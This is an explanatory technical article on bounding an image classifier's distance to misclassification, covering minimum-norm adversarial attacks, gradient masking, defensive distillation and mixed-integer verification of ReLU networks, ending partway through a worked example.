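# How far each input is from failure: attack upper bounds, verified lower bounds and Wasserstein failure bounds

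## The distance from an input to failure and why it is bounded from two sides

An image classifier maps an image's pixel values to one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers have known since about 2013 that tiny changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate neural network return the wrong label. Most studies of these adversarial examples fix a size of change in advance and count how many images the network still classifies correctly. An image's distance to failure is instead the size of the smallest change that causes an error. For most neural networks, finding this distance exactly takes too much computation, but it can be bounded from both sides. Attacks search for small changes that cause errors, and the size of any such change is an upper bound. Verification proves that all changes up to some size are harmless, which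 gives a lower bound.

### Margin, failure region and distance

A classifier with C classes computes C scores, f₁(x) to f_C(x), for an input x and outputs the class with the highest score. These scores are also known as logits. If y is the correct label of x, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the best other score:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over c ≠ y of f_c(x)

A positive margin means a correct answer and a negative one an error. A tie counts as an error here, the convention of Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. The failure region of x is the set of valid images on which the classifier gives a wrong answer, as judged by the label y of the original image. The distance to failure is the size of the smallest change δ that carries x into this region:

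r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that x + δ is a valid image in the failure region

If the classifier already gets x wrong, r(x) is zero.

### Measuring the size of a change

The double bars stand for a norm, which turns a list of pixel changes into one number. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change, however many other values change.

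Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. One grey level is then 1/255, or about 0.0039. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by one grey level is a change of 0.0039 in L∞, 0.22 in L2 and 12 in L1. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 is a change of 1 in all three norms.

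An input's distance to failure in one norm limits its distance in another. For an input with d values, the L2 norm of a change is at least its L∞ norm and at most √d times that, so the same holds for the distances to failure. These limits are loose, so in practice each norm needs its own measurement. For example, if a CIFAR-10 image has an L∞ distance of 8/255, its L2 distance lies somewhere between 0.03 and 1.74, a 55-fold range.

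It makes sense to judge failures by the original label only if the change is too small to turn the image into something else. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distances between images of different classes. In CIFAR-10 the closest pair was 0.27 apart in L∞, or about 69 grey levels, far above the radii of up to 10 grey levels that CIFAR-10 studies typically use. In a set of German traffic signs the closest pair was only 0.07 apart, so an L∞ radius of 0.1 around some signs includes a real sign of another class.

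### The linear case

For a linear classifier the distance has a formula. Take two classes, and let the correct one have the score w·x + b and the other the score 0, so that the margin is w·x + b. A change δ moves the margin by w·δ. Hölder's inequality limits this movement to ‖δ‖ₚ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The second norm is the dual of the first: L1 and L∞ are each other's duals, and L2 is its own. An error requires w·δ to cancel the whole margin, so δ must have size at least m(x)/‖w‖_q. Risse and colleagues also write down a change of exactly that size that does the job, which proves that

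rₚ(x) = m(x) / ‖w‖_q

for every correctly classified x.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.8, 0.3), and the classifier has w = (3, −4) and b = −0.5. The margin is 2.4 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7.

- In L∞ the dual norm of w is 3 + 4 = 7 and the distance is 0.1. The smallest change lowers the first pixel by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1.
- In L2 the dual norm is 5 and the distance is 0.14. The smallest change is (−0.084, 0.112), straight towards the boundary.
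- In L1 the dual norm is 4 and the distance is 0.175, all of it spent on the second pixel, which has the larger weight.

With more than two classes, one computes this quotient for each rival class, using the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and takes the smallest as the distance. The formula leaves out the limits on pixel values, so the true distance is larger if the nearest boundary point has pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1.

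The effect of dimension is hard to see with only two pixels. If a linear classifier has 3,072 weights of 0.01 each and the same margin of 0.7, the L∞ distance falls to 0.023, less than six grey levels. Each value has little effect on the output, but thousands of small changes in the right directions add up.

Linearity also makes it easier to convert between norms. Croce and Hein showed that if a linear classifier is safe up to ε₁ in L1 and up to ε∞ in L∞, it is safe up to at least √(ε₁ε∞) in L2. For the two-pixel image, this lower bound is 0.132, close to the true L2 distance of 0.14.

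### Why ReLU networks have no such formula

A ReLU network applies max(0, t) after each linear layer except the last, so each neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged. As long as no neuron switches, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and the formula above applies. The input space therefore splits into many-sided cells, each with its own linear function. Croce and Hein compare the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary of the local linear function with the distance from x to the nearest wall of the cell. If the boundary is nearer, its distance is the exact distance to failure, but if the wall is nearer, its distance is only a lower bound, because the linear function changes beyond the wall. A network with N neurons has up to 2^N on-off patterns, and the nearest failure may lie in any of the cells.

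No shortcut is likely to avoid this search in every case. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has a failure within a given radius of a correctly classified input is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a proposed failure can be checked quickly by measuring its distance and running the network once. It is NP-hard because ReLU networks can compute Boolean formulas, so a fast general method for finding failures would also decide whether any given formula has a satisfying assignment. Proving that no failure lies within the radius is coNP-complete, and for such problems no known kind of proof is always short and easy to check. The difficulty comes from the switching. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that in a network without switching, such questions are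 linear programs, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Marro and Lombardi chose networks that encode formulas, regardless of whether training would ever produce them. It was reasonable to hope that such networks are hard only because their weights line up exactly, and that a little random noise in the weights would make them easy. Similarly, the simplex algorithm for linear programs is slow on contrived problems but fast on average once noise is added to them.

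Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that adding random noise to a network's weights and biases does not guarantee that exact verification becomes easy. The proof turns a formula with k clauses into a network with one hidden layer, whose largest output over all inputs is (k − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. It starts from formulas that are either fully satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied under every assignment, two kinds that are NP-hard to tell apart. The largest output is at least k/60 above a fixed threshold if the formula is satisfiable and at least k/60 below it otherwise. The proof then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, whose original values lie between −1 and 1. The total effect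 of the noise grows in proportion to k, as the gap does, but noise this weak leaves the largest output on the same side of the threshold with probability at least 1 − e^(−k/8). A verifier that was always correct and ran in expected polynomial time on every such noisy network would therefore solve all NP problems in randomized polynomial time, which contradicts a standard assumption of complexity theory.

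This result still has little bearing on typical trained networks, because the random noise is added to a contrived network. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not predict running times on trained networks and does not rule out fast methods when few neurons can switch, the input dimension is small and fixed, or training has produced wide margins. But irregular weights alone are not a reason to expect exact verification to be easy.

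Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice. They report that mixed-integer programming solvers, one of the main tools for exact verification, have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. Even so, they put the limit of direct mixed-integer formulations at a few thousand ReLU neurons. Other verifiers can handle larger networks, but the networks that anyone can fully verify are still much smaller than most of those in use.

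### The bracket

When the exact distance is infeasible to compute, we can still bound it from above and below, but the two bounds require different kinds of evidence. An upper bound requires only one counterexample. If some image in the failure region lies at distance s from x, then r(x) ≤ s, and anyone with the network can confirm it. The smallest such s that an attack has found is the attack distance.

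A lower bound is a claim about every image in a ball around x. There are too many images to test one by one. If each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can go down one grey level, stay the same or go up one, there are more than 10^1465 combinations. Establishing a lower bound therefore requires a mathematical proof that covers the whole ball at once. When a sound method finds such a proof, the ball's radius is called a verified radius.

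Tang (2022) notes in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* that a failed attack at a fixed radius does not guarantee that the classifier is safe there. The search may have missed a failure inside the ball. Likewise, a verifier that cannot complete its proof has not shown that a failure exists.

The bracket is the interval from the verified radius to the attack distance. If a verifier proves an image safe up to 2 grey levels in L∞ and an attack finds a failure at 6, the distance to failure is between 2/255 and 6/255, and the gap ratio, the attack distance divided by the verified radius, is 3. A better attack can lower the upper end and a better verifier can raise the lower end, until the ratio reaches 1 and the distance is known exactly. If the verifier proves nothing beyond the image itself, the verified radius is zero and the ratio is infinite. Both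 ends must refer to the same network and the same norm. Comparing an attack distance in L2 with a verified radius in L∞ reintroduces the factor of up to 55 from the conversion between norms.

### From single inputs to a curve

The robustness curve collects the distances of many inputs. For each radius ε it gives the fraction of inputs whose distance to failure exceeds ε. Göpfert and Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed such curves as a replacement for measurements at one radius. (Some authors plot the complement, the fraction that fails.)

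For example, five images with distances of 0, 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 grey levels give a curve that starts at 80%, the ordinary accuracy, because the classifier already gets one image wrong. The curve falls to 60% at 2/255 and 20% at 8/255. Robust accuracy, the figure that most studies report, is the fraction of inputs that the classifier gets right under every change up to a fixed size ε. An input meets this condition exactly when its distance is greater than ε, so robust accuracy at 8/255 is the height of the curve at that point. Attack distances give a curve on or above the true one, as in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), and verified radii give a curve on or below it.

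Testing networks at a single perturbation radius can mislead, because the ranking of two networks can change with the radius. Risse and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on adversarial examples and the other trained to minimize a provable bound on its errors. At a radius of 1/255, the first classified 62% of images correctly and the second 57%, but at 8/255 the first classified 8% correctly and the second 27%. They also found that 12 of 22 papers on robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results at only one radius.

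### Random noise and confidence

The distance to failure is different from the probability of failure under random noise. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the first by whether any change within a ball causes an error, and the second by how often a change drawn at random from some distribution does. Noise smaller than the distance to failure never causes an error, but an input can be very close to a failure and still withstand almost all noise.

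This is normal in high dimensions. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform l_p and Gaussian noise*, showed that for linear classifiers, and for others whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the input, the L2 size of noise that causes errors at a given small rate is of the order of √d times the distance to failure. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the input across it, and in d dimensions that component is typically only about 1/√d of the noise's length. For example, suppose a flat boundary lies at an L2 distance of 0.5 from a CIFAR-10 image, and the image receives Gaussian noise with a typical length of 5, ten times that distance. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the noise crosses the boundary on average fewer than two times in 100 million draws. Finding no errors under random noise therefore does not establish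 a lower bound on the distance to failure.

Wang and colleagues proved that the worst failure probability over all noise distributions within the ball gives the same result as the worst single change, because a distribution can put all its weight on that change. A Wasserstein ball also allows a choice of distribution, but it limits how far probability mass may move on average.

Confidence also does not determine the distance to failure. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities, and a large margin gives a probability near 1. Multiplying w and b in the two-pixel example by ten raises the margin from 0.7 to 7 and the stated probability of the correct class from 67% to 99.9%, but the boundary does not move, so every distance stays the same. A margin must be divided by the appropriate norm of the weights to give a distance, and in a ReLU network those weights change from cell to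 cell.

Margins can still help rank inputs. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, compared margins with attack distances on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using networks trained to resist attacks. The two were strongly correlated for most networks, with correlations of up to 0.86. Two CIFAR-10 networks were exceptions, and for these a margin threshold low enough to leave most robust images unflagged missed many fragile ones.

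## Upper bounds from minimum-norm attacks

To bound an image's distance to failure from above, one needs a changed version of the image that the classifier gets wrong. A minimum-norm attack searches for the closest such version. For an image x with d pixel values, it tries to solve

minimize ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) ≤ 0 and x + δ in [0, 1]^d

where m is the margin. The first constraint requires an error and the second a valid image. Any δ that meets both gives a valid upper bound, so a poor search makes the bound loose, but never wrong.

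An upper bound doesn't require a search. If x shows a cat and the classifier correctly labels some photograph of a truck, the truck photograph lies in x's failure region, and its distance from x is an upper bound. Bisecting the line between the two images lowers the bound. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) uses ten such bisection steps as an optional start for its attack.

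Many robustness studies use projected gradient descent (PGD) instead of a minimum-norm attack. PGD searches for any error within a fixed radius of the original image. It repeatedly takes a small step that makes an error more likely, then moves the image back within the radius if the step went outside it. A success shows only that the distance to the nearest error is no more than the chosen radius, and each new radius needs a new run. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives an attack distance for each image, and these distances together give the whole robustness curve.

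### DeepFool: treating the network as linear

The constraint m(x + δ) ≤ 0 has no simple solution for a neural network, but it does for a linear classifier, where the distance is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied this formula repeatedly. Their attack computes the gradient ∇m, which gives the rate at which the margin changes with each pixel value, and treats it as the weight vector of a linear classifier. In L2, each step is

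x ← x − m(x) ∇m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖²

With several classes, the attack does this calculation for every rival class and steps towards the one that appears nearest. It stops at the first misclassification and enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary.

DeepFool was fast. On two networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes, its changes were more than ten times smaller than those of the single-step fast gradient sign method. But DeepFool has no step that brings the image back towards the original. Suppose the margin at distance t along some line is 2 − t − t². At t = 0 the margin is 2 and its slope is −1, so the linear formula puts the boundary at t = 2. The classifier already errs there, so DeepFool stops and returns 2.04, although the first failure on the line is at t = 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their method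 is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest change.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack: a penalty for correct answers

The first published attack on neural networks of this kind replaced the constraint with a penalty, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) made that approach much more effective. The attack it introduced, known as the Carlini-Wagner attack, minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0)

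in its L2 version. (This is the form for an arbitrary error. The original aims at a chosen wrong class and uses the gap between the best other score and that class's score.) The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the classifier towards an error. To keep pixel values valid, the attack writes each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w.

The weight c is hard to choose. The two-pixel linear classifier from the previous section had a margin of 0.7, an L2 weight norm of 5 and a distance of 0.14. For small c, the minimum of the penalized problem is at a distance of 2.5c. With c = 0.02, the search therefore stops at 0.05, where the classifier still gives the correct label. The minimum reaches the boundary only when c is at least 0.056. If all the weights and the bias were ten times larger, the boundary would be in the same place, but a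 c of 0.0056 would be enough. On a real network, a large c causes a different problem, because the first steps then move in whatever direction most easily produces an error, regardless of the size of the change.

The attack therefore runs the whole optimization for several values of c, using binary search to find the smallest one that produces an error. It can also start from several random points near the image, in case one search gets stuck. On CIFAR-10, its mean L2 distance was 0.17 when it targeted the easiest wrong class, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. Of the seven penalties tested, the worst gave distances about three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct class.

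Reaching this accuracy took more than 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet images, according to *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018). The paper also found that the best c on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ between images, a factor of about 65,000.

### DDN and FMN: an adjustable radius

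Rony and colleagues dropped the penalty and adjusted a radius ε instead. Their attack, DDN, repeats three steps:

1. Move the changed image a fixed length in the direction that increases the cross-entropy loss fastest.
2. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the image before the move was misclassified, and by 1 + γ if it was not.
3. Rescale the change to an L2 length of exactly ε and clip the pixel values to the valid range.

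The attack returns the smallest change that caused an error. Close to the boundary, successes and failures tend to alternate, and each pair of one success and one failure multiplies the radius ε by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². With γ = 0.05, the radius shrinks by only 0.25% per pair. DDN attacked the 1,000 ImageNet images in under ten minutes and found smaller changes than the Carlini-Wagner attack did.

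Rescaling every change to exactly ε works in L2 but hampers the search in other norms. The attack of Pintor and colleagues, FMN, treats ε as a cap: it shortens a change that is too long and leaves a shorter one alone. It handles L1, L2, L∞ and also L0, which counts how many values change. It follows the margin rather than the cross-entropy, and it sets the cap as follows:

- Before the first error, ε = ‖δ‖ + m(x + δ)/‖∇m(x + δ)‖_q, the current size plus the linear estimate of the remaining distance.
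- If the current image is misclassified, ε shrinks by the factor 1 − γ, or to the size of the best change so far if that is smaller.
- If an earlier image was misclassified but the current one is not, ε grows by the factor 1 + γ.

The value of γ falls during the run, so the swings across the boundary get smaller. FMN often came within 10% of its final median distance after 10 to 30 queries, but it took 631 for L1 on one MNIST network. A later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), tunes the attack's settings and starts without the cap so that it does not restrict the early steps.

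### FAB: following the boundary

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, corrects DeepFool's tendency to wander. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keep DeepFool's linear approximation at the current image xᵢ but use it twice. They compute the shift dᵢ that takes xᵢ to the approximate boundary and the shift d₀ that takes the original image x there, both within the valid pixel range. The next image is a weighted average:

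xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α)(xᵢ + η dᵢ) + α(x + η d₀)

The factor η is 1 or slightly more, to help cross the true boundary. The weight α is ‖dᵢ‖/(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖d₀‖), up to a fixed maximum. It is small when xᵢ is already near the boundary, since the linear approximation is reliable only near xᵢ. After each error, the attack moves the image a tenth of the way back towards x and continues, so it follows the boundary while getting closer to x. A short search along the line to x then tries to improve the best result.

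### ALMA and PDPGD: changing the penalty during the search

Unlike attacks that project onto a ball, penalty methods work for almost any measure of distance, including measures of perceived colour difference. Two later attacks kept the penalty but adjusted its weight at every step, so they don't need repeated runs.

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, adapted a standard method from constrained optimization. Their attack, ALMA, minimizes the distance plus a penalty function P with two parameters. The multiplier μ is the slope of P at the boundary, and ρ controls how sharply P rises on the side where the classifier is right. After each step, the attack computes the slope of P at the current margin, which is higher than μ if the classifier is still right and lower if it is wrong. It then sets μ to a weighted average of the old μ and this slope.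 If the attack has found no error and the margin has hardly improved over a set number of steps, it also increases ρ. Averaging keeps μ from jumping. On one MNIST image, it reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't affect the constraint.

In *PDPGD*, Matyasko and Chau (2021) describe the same idea as a game. One player changes the image to minimize λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ log(1 + e^m), and the other sets the weights, which add up to 1. λ₂ rises while the classifier is still right and falls when it errs. The basic version, PDGD, follows the gradient of the whole sum. This works poorly for the L1 and L∞ norms, which have kinks, and not at all for L0, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. PDPGD therefore takes a gradient step on the second term only, then shrinks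 the change using a formula specific to the norm. The L1 formula, for example, moves every pixel change towards zero by a fixed amount and sets changes smaller than that amount to zero.

### Combining attacks: *Adversarial Frontiers*

No attack is best on every image, but upper bounds are easy to combine because the smallest of several valid bounds is also valid. The standard ensemble, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence at a fixed radius. The first two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its step size automatically, and they use different loss functions. The third is FAB, and the fourth, Square, needs no gradients. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, relies on AutoAttack's results, which give a model's accuracy at one radius but no distance for each image.

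Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from minimum-norm attacks in July 2026. Their pool has seven attacks: PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero (for L0 only) and the new APGD-min. APGD-min keeps APGD's steps but lets the radius vary. It starts from the linear estimate of the distance, shrinks the radius after a misclassification and expands it otherwise, as FMN does. It also halves its step size at checkpoints and restarts from the best result so far.

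They tested 30 models that others had trained to resist attacks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model and norm. Besides its ordinary run, each attack had runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and most also had five random restarts. Any misclassification counted, even if it wasn't the targeted class. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries, each either a forward pass through the network to compute the scores or a backward pass to compute a gradient. For each image, the smallest distance found in any run is its point on what they call the attack frontier.

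Running every attack is too slow for routine use, so a search procedure selects combinations that use fewer queries. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds queries to whichever run gives the largest improvement per extra query, until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000. The combinations were chosen on 17 models and tested on the other 13. They rely on ALMA, PDGD and APGD-min in L2, and on APGD-min, PDPGD and FMN in L∞.

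The measure of improvement is the Attack Optimality Index, which comes from an earlier benchmark called AttackBench. Let A be the model's ordinary accuracy and ε_min the radius at which the frontier's robustness curve reaches zero. For an attack a,

AOI(a) = (A · ε_min − area under a's curve) / (A · ε_min − area under the frontier's curve)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε_min. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1.

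If the best distances in the pool for two correctly classified images are 2 and 4 grey levels, then ε_min is 4 and the area under the frontier's curve is the mean distance, 3. An attack that finds 3 and 4 has an area of 3.5 and an index of (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 3) = 0.5. If the true distances were 1 and 2, this attack would still score 0.5, and an attack that matched the pool's best distances would still score 1, even though its bounds would be twice the true distances. The index measures how close an attack comes to the best distances in the pool, not to the true distances. It also hides extreme failures because the areas stop at ε_min, so an attack that found 3 and 400 would also score 0.5.

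An index of 99% can also correspond to a distance error of more than 1%. If ε_min is four times the mean frontier distance and the ordinary accuracy is 100%, an attack with that index has a mean distance at least 3% above the frontier's.

The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query ensembles on the 13 held-out models. The reference radii in L1, L2 and L∞ are 12, 0.5 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

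| Norm | Mean index, AutoAttack | Mean index, ensemble | Models where the ensemble's index is at least as high | Models where the ensemble is at least as strong at the reference radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The comparison of indices is somewhat biased towards the ensembles. AutoAttack does not produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii per model and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve is convex, these lines lie above it and lower AutoAttack's score. The pool that defines the frontier also includes all the ensembles' attacks but not AutoAttack. Comparing accuracies at the reference radii avoids both problems. In L2, the ensembles lowered measured accuracy by 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack on average.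 For one ImageNet model, it fell from 20.3% with AutoAttack to 15.5% with the ensembles, so nearly a quarter of the images that had seemed safe were not. In L∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, by 0.2 points on average. Running both and keeping the smaller upper bound for each image would give the tightest result.

AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 queries at the reference radius, depending on the model and norm. More queries helped the ensembles most in L1, where their mean index rose from 97.8% at 4,000 queries to 98.9% at 12,000. In L∞ it rose only from 99.3% to 99.6%. Scionis and colleagues think attacks in L∞ have little room left to improve because that norm is so common in robustness tests and in the training of these models.

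They also used the distances to rank the models. One CIFAR-10 model ranked first of 20 in L∞ but 16th in L2. They suggest rejecting a new model early if its curve after 4,000 queries is below an established model's curve after 12,000, since further queries can only lower the new model's curve. This is a sensible way to decide where to spend computing time, but it does not prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's true curve may be lower than the new model's.

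### How an upper bound becomes badly loose

Attacks can give very different distances on the same network. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, Pintor and colleagues measured a median L1 distance of 109.4 with FAB and 1.96 with FMN, even after tuning each attack's settings for each image. Using FAB alone would have overstated the median distance by a factor of more than 55. On another MNIST network, trained against L∞ attacks, the median L2 distance was 4.22 with the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1.23 with FMN. An attack's settings can matter as much. On that second network, another boundary-following attack needed to change a median of 8 pixels when tuned for each image and 152 with the same settings for all images.

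Gradient masking is a common reason that attacks miss nearby failures. The gradients that guide the attack are wrong or zero, which can happen even without a deliberate defence. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) studied networks with ordinary training. Some had such large margins that the cross-entropy loss was almost exactly zero. The loss is then flat around the image, and limited numerical precision corrupts the small gradient that remains. One CIFAR-10 network had an apparent accuracy of 6.3% under PGD at an L∞ radius of 4/255. When they aimed the attack at the second most likely class, which makes the loss large again, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

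Gradients can also be misleading because the network is not smooth. When a change to the image switches ReLU neurons on or off, the gradient at the original image no longer describes how the network responds. A single gradient step of 8/255 switched 8% of the ReLU neurons in one network and 21% of its max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several values. Lee and Chandrakasan replaced both with smooth approximations when computing gradients. This usually made a difference of about one percentage point, but more than ten for a single-step attack on one network. Attacks that take many small steps are less affected because they recompute the gradient at each step.

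On some networks, a short search misses failures that a longer one finds. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one CIFAR-10 network with an excessive penalty on large weights and another without one. After five PGD steps at an L2 radius of 0.5, measured accuracy was 7.1% with the penalty and 0.1% without it, so the penalty seemed to help. After 100 steps, the penalized network's accuracy was also below 0.1%. Using too few restarts has a similar effect, since a search from one starting point may settle on a failure that is not the nearest.

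Targeting a class other than the nearest one also loosens the bound. With the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the mean L2 distance was 0.17 for the easiest incorrect class, 0.33 on average over the incorrect classes and 0.51 for the hardest. An attack on a random incorrect class would therefore give about twice the distance of one that tries them all. DeepFool and FAB choose the class that is nearest under the linear approximation, but another class may be nearer if the boundary is curved.

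### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is a well-documented case of measured robustness that disappeared under a better attack. The method trains a first network with all scores divided by a constant T, the temperature, before they become probabilities. It then uses those probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size, also at temperature T, and runs that network at T = 1. In its developers' tests on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% for training at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. At T = 100, the attack therefore gave no upper bound for almost every image.

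*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* explains why. Training at T = 100 makes the scores about a hundred times larger, and the average sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. At T = 1, the probabilities of the wrong classes are then so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them, and usually the gradient, to zero. This left the attack with no direction to follow, even though the boundary was still close.

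Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, scaled the scores back down inside the attack and made two other small changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average, or about 37 of 784. The full Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses scores instead of probabilities, succeeded on every image and changed 19 pixels on average, compared with 16 on an undefended network. The average L2 distance was 2.2 with distillation and 1.76 without it on MNIST, and 0.60 with distillation and 0.33 without it on CIFAR-10. Distillation may therefore have moved the boundary somewhat, but far less than the original tests suggested. The distillation temperature had almost no correlation with the L2 distance on MNIST.

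### Checks on an attack distance

Several checks can expose a loose bound even when the true distance is unknown. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because it can use an image from another class. If it fails on some images, the search is at fault. Another check, used by Pintor and colleagues, is to plot the median distance against the number of queries. If the distance is still falling, the bound is loose. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the bound is tight, because an attack also stops improving when its gradient is zero.

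Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive constant is a quick test for flat losses, because it does not move the boundary. If the attack distance changes, numerical problems are affecting the search. Croce and Hein proved that this rescaling does not change FAB's result, but an attack that follows the cross-entropy loss has no such guarantee.

Another test is to use attacks that do not need the network's gradients. A gradient attack with full access to the network should normally do better than an attack that uses only the outputs. Lee and Chandrakasan observed the reverse on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a sign of masked gradients. One can also attack an undefended network and try the resulting images on the defended one. The attack should go well past the undefended network's boundary, so that this network is confident in its wrong answer. On MNIST, images that fooled an undefended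 network by a large enough margin also fooled the distilled network every time. These images were farther from the originals than the nearest failures, but their distances were still valid upper bounds.

Scionis and colleagues do not include such tests in their ensembles. They use only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that the results are unreliable for networks with hidden gradients or with steps that lack useful gradients. On such a network, every attack in their pool could fail in the same way and still score close to 1 on the index.

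## Lower bounds from exact verification

A failed attack does not prove that a radius contains no failures. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that it contains none or returns a counterexample. In the worst case, the verifier may have to check every on-off pattern of the neurons, but on many trained networks it can rule out most patterns in large groups.

### Writing a network as inequalities

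Many complete verifiers rely on mixed-integer programming, which minimizes a function subject to linear inequalities when some of the variables must be whole numbers. The linear layers of a network already have this form. A ReLU, y = max(z, 0), does not, because it bends at zero. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each ReLU with an extra variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If z lies between l and u for every input under consideration, with l below zero and u above it, the constraints are

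- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The remaining constraint in each case holds automatically because l and u are valid bounds. The five constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

Their software, MIPVerify, combines these constraints for every neuron with the limits on pixel values and the radius, and requires a wrong class to have the highest score. If no values meet all the constraints, the radius is safe. Otherwise, the pixel values in any solution are a counterexample.

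### Bounding the neurons first

The bounds l and u have a large effect on the running time. If u is at most 0, the neuron is off for every input in the ball and y is 0. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and y equals z. In both cases the verifier doesn't need the variable a, so it has one fewer choice to explore.

MIPVerify computes these bounds before the main search. It begins with interval arithmetic, which assumes that every input to a neuron takes its worst value at the same time. This is fast, but the bounds get loose in deeper layers, where the worst values usually cannot occur together. MIPVerify then solves linear programs, which are slower but take more of the network into account, only for neurons whose state is still undecided, since tighter bounds would not help for the others.

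At small radii, few neurons are undecided, meaning that they could be either on or off. One CIFAR-10 network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 ReLUs, but only about 1,900 were undecided at an L∞ radius of 8/255. The number of undecided neurons predicts the running time better than the total number does. Two MNIST networks had the same design, with 4,804 ReLUs each. At a radius of 0.1, the one trained for provable robustness had 121 undecided neurons on average and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the one trained on adversarial examples had 546 and took 136 seconds. Loose bounds also slow verification. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of their absolute values, the average time on the network trained for provable robustness rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

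### A network small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a network with two inputs and two ReLUs has the margin

m(x) = 1 − max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

and the original input is the origin, where the margin is 1. Inputs may be negative here, as they are when software measures pixel values from a middle grey. The two ReLUs allow four on-off patterns, and in each of them the margin is linear:

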